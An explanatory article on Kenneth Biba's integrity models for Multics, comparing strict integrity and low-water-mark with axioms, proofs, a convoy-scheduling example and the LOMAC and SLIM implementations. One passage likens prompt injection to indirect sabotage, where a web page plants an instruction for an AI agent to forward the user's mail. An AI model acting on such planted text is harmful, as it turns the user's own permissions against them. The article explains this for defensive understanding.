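# Biba's strict integrity, low-water-mark and ring policies compared

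## What Biba's report set out to protect

The Biba model is a set of access-control rules that keep untrusted programs and data from corrupting trusted ones. Kenneth Biba devised it at MITRE, a non-profit research corporation in Bedford, Massachusetts, under contract to the US Air Force. He finished a first version in 1975, but people now usually cite the revision, MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (April 1977).

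Biba proposed strict integrity and two alternatives to it, though textbooks tend to use the name "Biba model" for strict integrity alone. The policies differ mainly in what happens when a trusted program tries to read something less trusted than itself. Strict integrity forbids the read. The low-water-mark policy allows it but then lowers the program's integrity level, while the ring policy allows it and leaves the program to check what it has read.

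### A secure kernel for Multics

The Air Force's Electronic Systems Division wanted a computer that people with different security clearances could use at the same time. It chose to build on Honeywell's Multics, a time-sharing system, which lets many users share one machine. Honeywell's *Project Guardian Prototype Secure Multics Specification* (1976) gives the goal as a secure Multics that the authorities could certify. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the standard account of the secrecy rules for the same project. In an introduction reprinted in UC Davis' *Early Computer Security Papers, Part I*, they describe the Air Force, MITRE and Honeywell as designing the project's security kernel together.

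A security kernel is the central hardware and software that decides whether to allow each access. It must check every access, and its designers must be able to prove that it enforces the stated policy. It must also be tamperproof, since an attacker who could rewrite it could stop it from enforcing the policy. Keeping the kernel unaltered is therefore an integrity problem, and the MITRE report covers it alongside the protection of users' own files and of information that matters to national security. The strict integrity, low-water-mark and ring policies are for protecting national security information. They are mandatory, meaning that someone outside the system sets the rules for an object and no user can relax them. Users can still restrict their own files further with access control lists, which name who may read or change a file. A suitably privileged program can edit these lists.

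### Why secrecy rules did not suffice

By the mid-1970s the project already had formal rules for secrecy. Every program and file had a security level. A program could read a file only if the program's level was at least as high as the file's, and it could write to a file only if the file's level was at least as high as its own. Information could then move only upward, even when a program misbehaved. But these rules did not stop an uncleared program from writing nonsense into a top-secret file, because writing upward leaks nothing.

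Biba's main example in the MITRE report is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs use it, so everyone should be able to read it. A few logistics programs depend on it in a national emergency, so almost no one should be able to change it. If the database has the lowest security level, everyone can read it, but the secrecy rules allow only the least-cleared programs to write to it, which is roughly the reverse of what its owners need. If it has the highest level, every program may write to it and only the most highly cleared may read it. No single level makes the database, in Biba's words, "observable by everyone" and "modifiable by no one".

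A stricter version of the secrecy rules allowed a program to write only to files at its own level. This protects the top-secret file from the uncleared program, but it does not help the route database. The database has to sit at the lowest level so that everyone can read it, and any program running at that level can still write to it. Shared code has the same problem. A logistics package may call a shared library routine that computes the best route, and all users should be able to run that routine. If an outsider can alter the routine, the logistics package will go wrong even though nobody has changed the package itself.

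Biba added an integrity label, independent of the security label. The route database can then carry a low security level, because disclosure does no harm, and a high integrity level, because sabotage would do great harm. Integrity remained a minority interest for some time. As late as 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that research had favoured confidentiality, which the defence establishment wanted, over the integrity that commercial users needed. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their view.

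### Subjects, objects and three kinds of access

The policies all use the same small vocabulary. A subject is an active element that reads, writes or calls others, such as a running program. An object is a passive store of information, such as a file. (An earlier model from Case Western Reserve University had called them agents and repositories. The word "agent" has since acquired another sense.)

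The MITRE report distinguishes three things a subject can do:

- It can observe an object, that is, read it. Biba defines observation by its effect: the subject tests the information, and its next state depends on what it finds.
- It can modify an object, changing it so that a later observer may end up in a different state than before.
- It can invoke another subject, asking it for a service. Biba counts this as a special case of modification, because the call itself alters the state of the subject that receives it. An ordinary subroutine call, in which control comes back to the caller, takes two invocations, and each side needs permission to invoke the other.

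Biba treats executing a file as observation, although many operating systems give execution its own permission. A subject that runs a program file gets its instructions by reading that file, so for his purposes the two are equivalent. Any rule about reading therefore covers code as well as data. This has large consequences when the subject is a language model, because any text it reads may act as an instruction.

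### Integrity levels

Each subject and each object has an integrity level, written il(s) for a subject s and il(o) for an object o. An object's level reflects how much damage its sabotage could do. Biba borrowed the names of the military secrecy classes and redefined them in terms of unauthorised modification:

| Integrity class | Expected effect of unauthorised modification on national security |
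|---|---|
| TOP SECRET | exceptionally grave damage |
| SECRET | serious damage |
| CONFIDENTIAL | damage |

The names can mislead a modern reader because a TOP SECRET object in this sense need not be secret. The route database, for example, could be public.

A subject's level indicates how far its user and its makers can trust it not to corrupt data. The user's trustworthiness sets a permitted range of levels, and the subject should get the lowest level in that range at which it can still do its job, following the principle of least privilege. For people, Biba accepted existing security clearances because he thought that someone trusted not to divulge information was unlikely to sabotage it, and that human behaviour could not be divided neatly enough to justify separate vetting. That assumption suits cleared military staff better than software, since a program may be incapable of leaking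 anything and still be full of errors.

The class is only half of a level. The other half is a set of compartments, which divide subjects and objects by area of work. The MITRE report suggests logistics, simulation, real-time command and control, and budget control. One level is less than or equal to another (Biba writes "leq") when its class is no higher and all its compartments are among the other's. In symbols, for classes c and d and compartment sets K and L:

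(c, K) leq (d, L) if and only if c ≤ d and K ⊆ L.

Three classes and four compartments give 3 × 2⁴ = 48 possible levels, and many pairs of them are unordered. For example, SECRET with logistics is neither above nor below SECRET with budget control. Clearance for one does not clear a program for the other, however carefully someone has checked it.

Mathematicians call this kind of structure a lattice. It is a partial order in which any two levels have a greatest lower bound, the highest level that lies at or below both. For example, neither TOP SECRET with logistics nor SECRET with logistics and simulation dominates the other. Their greatest lower bound is SECRET with logistics, which combines the lower of the two classes with the only compartment they share. Biba writes this operation as "min", and it determines how far to trust something that draws on two sources. Without compartments, the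 order is CONFIDENTIAL below SECRET below TOP SECRET.

Labels have no effect unless some mechanism checks them, and Biba considers both when the check happens and how fine-grained it is. Someone could check a finished program once and confirm that it touches only certain named files. If users can rename files, that result stops being reliable once someone gives one of those names to a different file. Multics allowed this kind of change, so Biba concentrated on policies that the kernel enforces at every access. The check must also be as fine-grained as the policy, because a mechanism that can only allow or deny access to a whole file cannot enforce a policy that protects parts of it.

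### The knife and the poisoned food

Biba calls an improper modification sabotage, meaning a change to a subsystem that nobody considered when they first verified that the subsystem behaves properly. He classifies threats by their source and by how they work, and illustrates both with threats to a person's body.

A direct attack from outside, like an assault with a knife, occurs when a hostile program overwrites another program's data or code. An indirect attack from outside is like poison hidden in food. The victim runs a subroutine or relies on data that an attacker has prepared, a trick known as a Trojan horse. The MITRE report also lists threats from within. It compares a program that rewrites its own code to suicide with a gun, and one that does so inadvertently, because it set up its pointers badly, to death through neglect of one's health. Biba leaves threats from within to program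 verification, reasoning that access controls cannot generally stop a program from harming itself.

The policies must deal with both direct sabotage, which is an improper write by an untrusted subject, and indirect sabotage, which is an improper write that untrusted data or code causes a trusted subject to make. The kernel can detect direct sabotage comparatively easily, because it only has to compare the subject's level with the object's. Indirect sabotage is harder to detect because the subject is authorised to write. The kernel would have to trace where the information originated and how it arrived.

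Biba calls such a route an information transfer path, a chain in which each subject reads one object and then writes the next. Suppose a hostile user alters a report on road conditions. A summarising program reads the report and writes a digest, and a logistics program reads the digest and writes a convoy schedule. The false information reaches the schedule through these two programs, even though the hostile user has no permission to modify it.

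The bodily example also hints at two remedies. One is to keep likely attackers away from the victim, and the other is to keep them from cooking the victim's food. All three policies include some version of the first remedy, which protects against the knife, but they differ in how they handle the food.

### What has to be true at the start

Biba uses "integrity" to mean consistency with a standard, whether or not the standard is a good one. A subsystem has integrity if one can trust it to keep to a well-defined code of behaviour. He explicitly assumes that somebody outside the system has already established, by program verification or some other means, that the subsystem behaves properly. The policies in the MITRE report aim to stop anyone from corrupting it afterwards.

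An integrity policy can hardly avoid placing some trust in subjects, however carefully the kernel controls their input. The lecturer in Purdue's course *Access Control* explains why by comparing integrity with secrecy. Withholding a secret from a program is enough to keep the program from leaking it, but a program can produce bad data without having read any.

The premise also limits what the policies can guarantee. If someone assigns a program a higher level than its trustworthiness justifies, the rules will protect its mistakes too. Biba aimed to prevent deliberate, malicious modification, and his policies do little about accidents. He concedes that a privileged program will occasionally make an improper change by mistake.

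### Agents and planted instructions

The same concern has returned with AI agents. An agent is a language model that acts for a user by calling tools in a loop. At each turn the model reads its context, which typically holds the user's request, the developer's instructions and the results of earlier steps. The model may respond with a tool call, a structured request to open a web page, search a mailbox or send a payment. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model then chooses its next step. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a line in a web page telling it to forward the user's mail, and hopes that the model will act on them as if they came from the user. In Biba's terms the running agent is a subject and the web page is an object of low integrity. A successful injection is indirect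 sabotage, because the attacker uses the page to misdirect an agent that has permission to send the mail. Biba's premise that a subject initially behaves properly is much less certain for a language model than it was for a verified kernel.

### A test in five steps

A short sequence of accesses is enough to bring out how the policies differ. Take a subject at SECRET, with compartments left aside, and let it be a logistics program that plans convoys. It attempts the following, in this order:

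1. It reads a TOP SECRET object, the transport-route database.
2. It writes a SECRET object, the convoy schedule.
3. It reads a CONFIDENTIAL object, a file of road reports that less trusted users can edit.
4. It writes the SECRET convoy schedule again.
5. It writes a CONFIDENTIAL object, by adding a note to the file of road reports.

The objects start at the levels given. If a step is refused, the program goes on to the next one. The program never tries to write to an object above its own starting level, because all three policies forbid that and the attempt would not distinguish them. The program makes the same write request to the schedule twice, and between the two it only reads the road reports. If that read and the second write both succeed, they form an information transfer path from a CONFIDENTIAL object to a SECRET one.

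## Strict integrity: refuse the untrusted read

Strict integrity blocks the path from the road reports to the convoy schedule at the first step, the read. A subject may not observe anything below its own integrity level, so it cannot read what an attacker has put in a less trusted file.

### The axioms

The MITRE report states the policy in three axioms, A3.6 to A3.8. Below, s, s₁ and s₂ are subjects, o is an object, and ≤ stands for Biba's "leq".

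| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A3.6 | s observes o ⇒ il(s) ≤ il(o) | A subject may read only objects at or above its own level. |
| A3.7 | s modifies o ⇒ il(o) ≤ il(s) | A subject may write only objects at or below its own level. |
| A3.8 | s₁ invokes s₂ ⇒ il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) | A subject may call only subjects at or below its own level. |

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since an access control list can still block a request.

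A3.7 stops direct sabotage. That would be enough if every authorised write came from a non-malicious program, but Biba pointed out that nobody can assume this once users run software written by strangers. A3.6 therefore lets a subject observe only data and code at least as trusted as itself. Because Biba counted execution as observation, the same axiom keeps a trusted program from running an untrusted library routine.

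These axioms give the transport-route database the protection it needs. If the database has the highest integrity level and every compartment, every subject is at or below its level and may read it. Only a program at the highest integrity level may change it, and under the secrecy rules that program must also run at the lowest security level, the same as the database's. The shared routine for finding the best route can have the same labels.

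Compartments have a less obvious effect. Adding one raises a subject's level, which lets it write more and read less. Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, a lecture for a University of Texas course, works through an example with two classes, H (high) and L (low), and compartments A, B and C:

| | Object 1: L, {A, B, C} | Object 2: L, { } | Object 3: L, {B, C} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 1: H, {A, B, C} | write | write | write |
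| Subject 2: L, { } | read | read, write | read |
| Subject 3: L, {A, B} | read | write | no access |

In this example, the least trusted subject can read every object and the most trusted can read none. Subject 3 has no access to Object 3 because neither level is at or below the other. Only one cell allows both reading and writing, and its subject and object have equal levels. In general, a subject can both read and write an object only when their levels are equal, because reading requires il(s) ≤ il(o) and writing requires il(o) ≤ il(s). A program that edits a file in place therefore has to run at that file's level.

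### Why no path leads upward

Biba's main result about the policy, theorem T3.2, concerns information transfer paths of any length. Suppose a path runs from object o₁ to object oₙ₊₁ through subjects s₁ to sₙ, so that each sᵢ observes oᵢ and modifies oᵢ₊₁. The theorem states that

il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

The proof takes one link at a time. Since sᵢ observed oᵢ, A3.6 gives il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ). Since sᵢ modified oᵢ₊₁, A3.7 gives il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ). Putting the two together,

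il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ),

so no single link ends higher than it began. The relation ≤ is transitive, which means that the links can be chained:

il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(oₙ) ≤ … ≤ il(o₁).

No single read or write can move information to a higher integrity level, so a chain of them cannot either. Levels are fixed under this policy, so the kernel does not need to keep a record of which subject read which object, or when.

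Strict integrity prevents the summarising program from reading the report on road conditions and passing a digest of it to the logistics program. The report is CONFIDENTIAL and the convoy schedule is SECRET. If the summariser runs at SECRET, the kernel does not let it read the report. If it runs at CONFIDENTIAL, it can read the report, but its digest can be no higher than CONFIDENTIAL, so the logistics program may not read the digest.

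The theorem covers only information that passes through labelled objects. Programs can also affect one another in other ways, such as by using up memory. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) discusses such covert channels as a threat to secrecy and treats them as an engineering problem outside the scope of these models. The designers of KSOS, a secure operating system of the period, had a broader aim. According to *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981), their informal definition required that a low-integrity process be unable to affect the operation of a higher-integrity one in any way.

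### The five steps

The logistics program starts at SECRET and makes its five requests in order:

| Step | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the TOP SECRET route database | SECRET ≤ TOP SECRET holds | allowed |
| 2. Write the SECRET convoy schedule | SECRET ≤ SECRET holds | allowed |
| 3. Read the CONFIDENTIAL road reports | SECRET ≤ CONFIDENTIAL fails | refused |
| 4. Write the SECRET convoy schedule | SECRET ≤ SECRET holds | allowed |
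| 5. Write the CONFIDENTIAL road reports | CONFIDENTIAL ≤ SECRET holds | allowed |

Only the third step fails. The program stays at SECRET, so its second write to the schedule succeeds, as the first did. Nothing from the road reports has influenced the schedule. This protects it from a forged report, but the program may also send a convoy over a bridge that a genuine report listed as closed.

In the last step the program adds a note to a file that it cannot read. To write to a file on Multics, a program must also be able to observe every directory above it, so the road reports would have to sit in a directory at SECRET or higher. Biba's rule for directories permits this. A directory's level must be at least as high as that of everything in it, because someone who can change the names in a directory can substitute one file for another. Integrity levels therefore stay the same or fall as one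 goes down the file system from the root.

### The secrecy rules turned upside down

Biba described strict integrity as the "complement" or "dual" of the secrecy policy that Bell and LaPadula had formalised. Their policy lets a subject s observe an object o only if sl(o) ≤ sl(s), and modify it only if sl(s) ≤ sl(o), where sl is the security level. Reversing both inequalities and replacing sl with the integrity level il gives A3.6 and A3.7. Information therefore moves down in integrity, whereas under Bell and LaPadula's rules it moves up in secrecy.

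Sandhu argues that the two models do not differ fundamentally, because "up" and "down" are conventions. With the least trusted level at the top of the integrity lattice, information flows upward in both models, and a mechanism that enforces one policy can enforce the other once the levels are relabeled.

The two policies still need separate labels. If one label served for both, a subject could read or write only objects with exactly its own label, and no information would pass between levels at all. With separate labels, the MITRE report combines the two orders into one:

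(sl, il) ≤ (sl′, il′) if and only if sl ≤ sl′ and il′ ≤ il.

The second inequality is reversed because integrity is the dual of secrecy. The combined levels also form a partial order, and their access rules have the same form as the secrecy rules alone. The project already had a method for proving that a kernel enforced the secrecy rules, and Biba could extend it to cover both policies.

According to Sandhu, several operating systems, databases and network products for the military implemented this combination. He also describes a scheme that Lipner designed for conventional data processing. It allowed 192 combinations of labels, of which Lipner used nine, and it exempted system-control programs from the rule against writing secret information downward.

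The symmetry does not extend to trust, since only an integrity policy has to rely on programs to produce good data. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture slides, distinguishes several meanings of such trust. Strict integrity requires only that a program produce output fit for its own level when all its input comes from that level or above. The program doesn't need to handle lower-level input safely, because the kernel never lets it read any.

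### Why Biba recommended it

Biba compared his mandatory policies at the end of the MITRE report and suggested strict integrity as the most suitable for Multics users. His first reason was that it gave "the greatest practicable protection". The ban on reading down is a serious obstacle to anyone trying to plant a Trojan horse. He thought the low-water-mark policy offered similar protection but considered it undesirable in practice because a program's level changes while it runs.

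Recovery is also simpler under strict integrity. When the system refuses a forbidden read, the program keeps its integrity level and all its permissions. It can then look for a more trusted source or continue without the data.

His other main reason was simplicity. He cited work by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman on how hard it is to devise effective access policies of arbitrary design, and he argued that a simple rule applied everywhere is the easiest to enforce certifiably. This mattered because the authorities had to certify the project's product. Under strict integrity, the kernel compares two fixed labels at each access, and its designers write the same few conditions into the formal specification of each operation.

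Biba expected the policy to be most useful where many subsystems need different degrees of protection and share data and code across levels. He saw less benefit where all the shared objects sit at the highest level, because reading them is then always legal and the convention that put them there already provides the protection A3.6 would enforce. Access control lists might be enough in such a system.

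The name "Biba model" has since come to mean strict integrity. Millen (2011) identifies it in the encyclopedia entry *Biba Model* as the version that became well known as Biba's policy, and Young says that only this version had much continuing influence. Its duality with the secrecy rules probably helped, because anyone who understood those rules could learn strict integrity by reversing them, and anyone who had built a kernel for them already had most of what strict integrity required. By 1981 the designers of KSOS and of another secure kernel, SCOMP, planned to include it.

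### What the refusals cost

Biba acknowledged that strict integrity makes many objects unreadable to a given subject. The kernel checks only a file's label, so it withholds accurate road reports as well as forged ones. Lowering the logistics program to CONFIDENTIAL would let it read the reports but prevent it from writing the SECRET schedule. To do both, it would need a level that satisfied SECRET ≤ il(s) ≤ CONFIDENTIAL, and no such level exists.

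Landwehr reports that Bonyun considered strict integrity too constraining to be useful and proposed a slightly weaker "semi-dual" of the secrecy rules. Biba expected some sites to find strict integrity too cumbersome and named the ring policy as a viable alternative for them. The objection is strongest for programs whose job is to use outside information. The rule would rarely affect a program that works from a fixed set of vetted files.

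The policy also doesn't prevent accidents, because a SECRET program can satisfy every axiom and still miscalculate and write a bad schedule. Catching such mistakes takes finer checks based on knowledge of the application.

The policy also fails when labels are wrong. If an administrator loads a forged file and marks it SECRET, every SECRET program may read it and T3.2 still holds.

Another difficulty is what an object's label means. The Purdue University slides distinguish the quality of the information in an object from the object's importance. Biba assigned levels by importance, but A3.6 uses them as evidence of quality, since it lets a subject rely on anything labelled at or above its own level. This works if an important object's contents are sound to begin with, because A3.7 then keeps less trusted subjects from spoiling them. But the contents may be poor from the start. A file of enemy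 positions, for example, might be vital to a campaign and still consist of guesses.

Builders had little guidance on how to choose integrity labels. Landwehr found that the KSOS and SCOMP designers had specified only three integrity levels, for system administrators, operators and users, and that it was unclear how they would assign these levels to the objects in the system.

### Helpers that cannot answer

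A trusted program might try to get around A3.6 by delegating the reading. The logistics program could ask a CONFIDENTIAL helper to read the road reports and tell it whether a bridge is open. A3.8 permits the request, because the helper is below the caller, but the reply is a problem.

Biba treated a call as a one-way signal. In general he required that the caller not even learn whether the call had succeeded. A caller that wants a result therefore needs the helper to invoke it in turn, and A3.8 applies to both invocations:

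- for the call, il(helper) ≤ il(caller);
- for the return, il(caller) ≤ il(helper).

Both conditions hold only if the levels are equal. A SECRET caller can therefore start a CONFIDENTIAL helper, but the helper cannot return control to it. The helper cannot pass its answer through a file either, because A3.7 would limit the file to CONFIDENTIAL or below and A3.6 would stop the caller from reading it. Even a one-word answer about the bridge is information from an untrusted source, and a false "yes" could send the convoy the wrong way. Some AI agent designs similarly keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions.

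Calls in the other direction fail at the start because a CONFIDENTIAL process may not invoke a SECRET one. Biba applied this rule, A3.8, only to calls between processes, since applying it to every use of trusted software would be crippling. On Multics, a process that runs a library routine is reading a stored program, so A3.6 applies and the process may use any routine at or above its own level. The routine runs with the process's permissions, even if its own label is higher. Requests to the kernel pass through fixed entry points that a separate hardware mechanism guards.

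The logistics program can use the road reports only if someone raises their label or copies their contents into a more trusted file. The axioms do not specify how to do this safely. Clark and Wilson later addressed this gap with certified procedures for accepting untrusted data.

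## Low-water-mark: allow the read and lower the reader

Under the low-water-mark policy, the logistics program may read the road reports, but the kernel then lowers the program to their integrity level, CONFIDENTIAL. From then on, the program can't change the SECRET convoy schedule. The policy thus blocks the flow of information from the reports to the schedule at the write instead of at the read.

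### The ring in the bathtub

Biba adapted the idea from a secrecy mechanism in ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built for classified government and military work. *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system* (Weissman, 1969) describes a dispute over how a computer should classify a file that a user creates from existing ones. Operations staff feared that an automatic method would classify too many files too high, and security officers feared the opposite.

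ADEPT-50 settled the matter by keeping a running record for each job, meaning the set of programs a user ran after logging in. The record held the highest classification A and all the compartments C of the files the job had opened so far. When the job opened its e-th file, f, the system updated both:

A(e) = max{A(e−1), A(f)}

C(e) = C(e−1) ∪ C(f)

A started at the lowest classification and C started empty. A new file received the current values when the job created it and again when the job closed it, in case the job had opened something more sensitive in the meantime. Weissman called the record a "high-water mark", after the ring that water leaves in a bathtub. He found that it rarely classified files too low but tended to classify those created late in a job too high. For example, a routine memo written in the afternoon would have been classified TOP SECRET if the same job had opened a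 TOP SECRET file that morning.

ADEPT-50's high-water mark determined only how the system labelled new files. A job kept the clearance it received at login, so one cleared for SECRET could read a secret file and then write to an existing unclassified one. Biba pointed out in a footnote that this left ADEPT-50 open to Trojan horses. His version of the mark tracks integrity, so it falls instead of rising, and it limits what the subject may write.

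### The axioms

The MITRE report numbers the axioms A3.1 to A3.3. Here il(s) is the subject's level just before an access, and il′(s) is its level just after.

| Axiom | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| A3.1 | after s observes o, il′(s) = min{il(s), il(o)} | Reading a less trusted object lowers the subject to that object's level. |
| A3.2 | s modifies o ⇒ il(o) ≤ il(s) | A subject may write only objects at or below its current level. |
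| A3.3 | s₁ invokes s₂ ⇒ il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) | A subject may call only subjects at or below its current level. |

The rules for writing and calling are the same as in strict integrity, but a subject's level can now change between accesses. No axiom forbids a read. Objects keep their levels.

The wording given for A3.1 is exact only when one level lies below the other. When the two are unordered, min gives their greatest lower bound, which can differ from both. For classes c and d and compartment sets K and L,

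min{(c, K), (d, L)} = (min{c, d}, K ∩ L).

Suppose a planning program runs at SECRET with the compartments logistics and budget control. It reads a terrain model labelled TOP SECRET with logistics and simulation. The lower class is SECRET and the only shared compartment is logistics, so the program drops to SECRET with logistics. It can still write a convoy schedule with that label, but it can no longer update a budget file. Although the terrain model has a higher class than the program, reading it removes budget control from the program's label because the model's label lacks that compartment.

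Once lowered, a subject's level never rises again. Each demotion lowers the class by at least one step or removes at least one compartment, so with three classes and four compartments a subject can undergo at most six demotions. The kernel does not need to record which objects a subject has read, since the current level already reflects all of them.

### The same guarantee about paths

Theorem T3.1 makes the same promise as strict integrity's T3.2. If an information transfer path runs from object o₁ to object oₙ₊₁, then

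il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

Consider one link, in which subject sᵢ reads oᵢ and then writes oᵢ₊₁. By A3.1, the read leaves the subject at or below il(oᵢ). Anything else it reads before the write can only lower it further. When it comes to write, therefore, il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ). A3.2 allows the write only if il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ), and so

il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ).

Combining the inequalities for each link gives the theorem. Strict integrity requires il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ) before the subject may read, whereas low-water-mark allows the read and lowers the subject's level if necessary to make the inequality hold.

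Because levels change, the proof depends on timing in a way that the proof for strict integrity does not. Biba assumes that each access is indivisible, that a second access to an object waits until the first has finished, and that each subject on the path reads before it writes. The first assumption is hard to satisfy on a real computer, where a program usually opens a file once and then writes to it many times. If the kernel checked levels only when a program opened a file, T3.1 would fail, because the logistics program could open the schedule while still at SECRET, read the road reports, and then copy them into the already open schedule.

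Unlike strict integrity, the low-water-mark policy lets a SECRET program read CONFIDENTIAL data and still write CONFIDENTIAL objects, so the program's output must be fit for that level. Lecture slides from Purdue University describe the underlying assumption that a subject does not introduce bad information on its own, though its sources may contaminate it.

### The five steps

The logistics program again starts at SECRET.

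| Step | Result | Program's level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the TOP SECRET route database | allowed | SECRET |
| 2. Write the SECRET convoy schedule | allowed | SECRET |
| 3. Read the CONFIDENTIAL road reports | allowed | CONFIDENTIAL |
| 4. Write the SECRET convoy schedule | refused | CONFIDENTIAL |
| 5. Write the CONFIDENTIAL road reports | allowed | CONFIDENTIAL |

The first step leaves the program's level unchanged, since min{SECRET, TOP SECRET} is SECRET. In the third step the program reads which bridges are closed, but in the fourth it cannot write that information into the schedule. By the last step it is at the same level as the road reports, so it can read and edit that file in place.

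The schedule keeps what the program wrote in step 2. The program had not yet read the road reports, so that version cannot contain anything from them, and the kernel does not need to undo the write.

The order of the requests affects the outcome under low-water-mark but not under strict integrity. Under low-water-mark, both writes to the schedule fail if the program reads the road reports first, and both succeed if it reads them after the second write. A programmer therefore has to put trusted writes before untrusted reads, which is possible only when the writes do not depend on those reads.

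### Authority that shrinks only when it must

The best argument for the policy is that a program keeps its level until it reads something less trusted. On a day when the route database answers every query, the logistics program stays at SECRET. A program that has finished its trusted writing can read anything with no practical loss. Strict integrity, by contrast, requires someone to choose a program's level in advance, and a program that turns out to need lower-level input cannot read it. Stony Brook University's *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)* gives this as one of two reasons for preferring low-water-mark; the other is that strict integrity blocks some operations that would have been safe.

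Timothy Fraser of NAI Labs implemented the policy on Linux in LOMAC, a module that administrators could load into a standard kernel. Fraser explains in *LOMAC* (2001) that earlier systems with mandatory controls had not caught on, probably because they were incompatible with existing software or took too much work to administer. LOMAC had two levels. System programs, libraries and configuration files were high, while users' files and the network were low. A new process inherited the level of the process that created it. The first process on the machine was high, and an ordinary user's shell fell to low as soon as it read that user's settings. A network server fell when it received its first message, which was when an attacker might first have reached it. LOMAC could therefore sort processes into levels without a list of the site's users or servers.

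Fraser offered an anecdote as evidence that people could tolerate this. He had been testing LOMAC on the workstation of his laboratory's chief scientist, who had to turn it off while Fraser fixed a serious bug. Fraser reinstalled it on 31 January 2001 and forgot to tell anyone. The chief scientist found out only when Fraser mentioned it 11 days later. The chief scientist had used the machine only lightly in that time, and Fraser acknowledged that nobody had formally studied LOMAC's usability. In his benchmarks, compiling a Linux kernel took 3.1% longer with LOMAC running.

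LOMAC achieved this partly by using few integrity levels. An early version supported three, but people had to run separate text editors for files at different levels, and Fraser left the feature out of the later prototype. He also exempted a short list of trusted programs from demotion. The system log daemon, for example, collects messages from low processes and writes them to a high log file, a transfer the policy is meant to prevent. The secure remote login program was also exempt because remote administration depended on it. An attacker who took over an exempt program running at the high level could damage anything on the system without LOMAC intervening.

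Demotion also lowers programs that still work properly after reading low-level data. LOMAC could not distinguish these from programs that the data had subverted. It also gave no protection within the low level, where a compromised server could still destroy users' files.

### How a program locks itself out

Biba thought the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior" in practice. By reading a lower-integrity object, a subject can lose the ability to modify objects it needs to change. The logistics program might open the road reports to check a single bridge and then be unable to enter the detour in the schedule. It also can no longer modify any other SECRET file it maintains, such as a fuel ledger. It cannot call a SECRET program to make the change either, because A3.3 now forbids the call.

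Lowering the reader makes it hard to write general-purpose code. A routine that saves a file may work for one caller and fail for another, depending on what each has read. A routine that reads a low-integrity settings file demotes any process that runs it. Biba called programming under these conditions "awkward at best", since each read can change which objects a subject may modify.

He considered the problem serious because there is "no recovery short of reinitializing the subject". Someone can start the logistics program afresh at SECRET, but the new process has none of the old one's working memory. If the old process saved its findings about the bridge, it could save them only in an object at CONFIDENTIAL or below, and the new process will be demoted as soon as it reads them. (AI agents that keep notes between sessions run into the same difficulty.)

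Delegating the reading to a helper runs into the same obstacle as under strict integrity. The helper can start at SECRET, but reading the road reports demotes it, and receiving its answer would then demote the logistics program too. Delegation works only for tasks that need no reply, such as printing the reports for a human planner.

An attacker can cause the lock-out deliberately by editing a CONFIDENTIAL file that the logistics program is likely to read. Reading the file demotes the program even if the file contains nothing false. The schedule stays free of corruption, as T3.1 guarantees, but it goes out of date because the program can no longer update it.

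### Files that are already open

The lock-out is most disruptive when it happens partway through a task. A program opens a file, the program's level then falls, and the system denies it further operations on that file. Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014) call this self-revocation in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*. Most programs can handle a failure to open a file, because files are often missing or protected. Few are written to handle a write that fails for lack of permission once the file is open, so the program may crash or leave its output half written.

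If the logistics program held the schedule open from step 2 to step 4, the schedule might list only the first half of the convoys. The policy has kept untrusted information out of the schedule, as intended, but an officer relying on it would still have an incomplete file.

Fraser ran into self-revocation in his first prototypes. *LWM (Was RFC: Requirements...)* (Fraser, 2000), a message to the TrustedBSD mailing list, describes what happened when he listed the machine's running processes and sent the list to a program that displays text a page at a time. Both programs were high, as was the pipe that carried the first program's output to the second. The listing program read some system information at the low level and was demoted. LOMAC then blocked it from writing its list to the pipe, because a low process may not write to a high object. The display program received nothing and showed an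 empty screen.

His remedy was to treat all the processes in one job as a single subject. When the policy demoted the listing program, it demoted the display program too, and data could pass between them because neither had any high-level authority left to protect. This worked for commands that people typed at a terminal, but it caused trouble with some scheduled jobs that use pipes differently. It also demotes processes that have not read anything untrusted themselves.

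SLIM, a later low-water-mark module for Linux, was designed to withdraw permissions cleanly when it demoted a process. Kylene Jo Hall (2006) gave other kernel developers the example of a process that is writing a user's file when it tries to read an untrusted one. SLIM first revoked the process's write access to all files at the user's level, including open ones, and then allowed the read. Any write completed during the revocation would have come from a process that had not yet read the untrusted data. The kernel developer Alan Cox objected in a reply, *SLIM main patch* (2006), that revocation often means little because there are many ways to get data out of a file handle once a program has opened it.

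Memory mapping is one reason revocation is difficult. A program can have the system map a file into its memory and then change the file by changing that memory, without calling the kernel again. LOMAC checked levels at each ordinary read and write, but Fraser acknowledged that a process could bypass these checks through a mapping. He suggested checking more strictly when a program first maps a file and withdrawing dangerous mappings on demotion. DragonFly BSD's manual page *mac lomac.4* documents a later version of LOMAC that can revoke shared mappings when it demotes a process, if the administrator has configured it to. Without such a measure, the kernel does not meet the assumption behind T3.1 that it checks every write against the subject's current level.

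Sze and colleagues moved the failure earlier. Their system tracks which demotions would cut a program off from something it is still using. According to Stony Brook University, the system stops the program from opening the less trusted file in those cases, instead of allowing the read and failing a later write. If the logistics program still had the schedule open at step 3, the system would refuse it access to the road reports, and the program could finish its work. If it had closed the schedule, it could read the reports and would be demoted. Sze and colleagues report that the method works with existing applications and slows them by only a few per cent.

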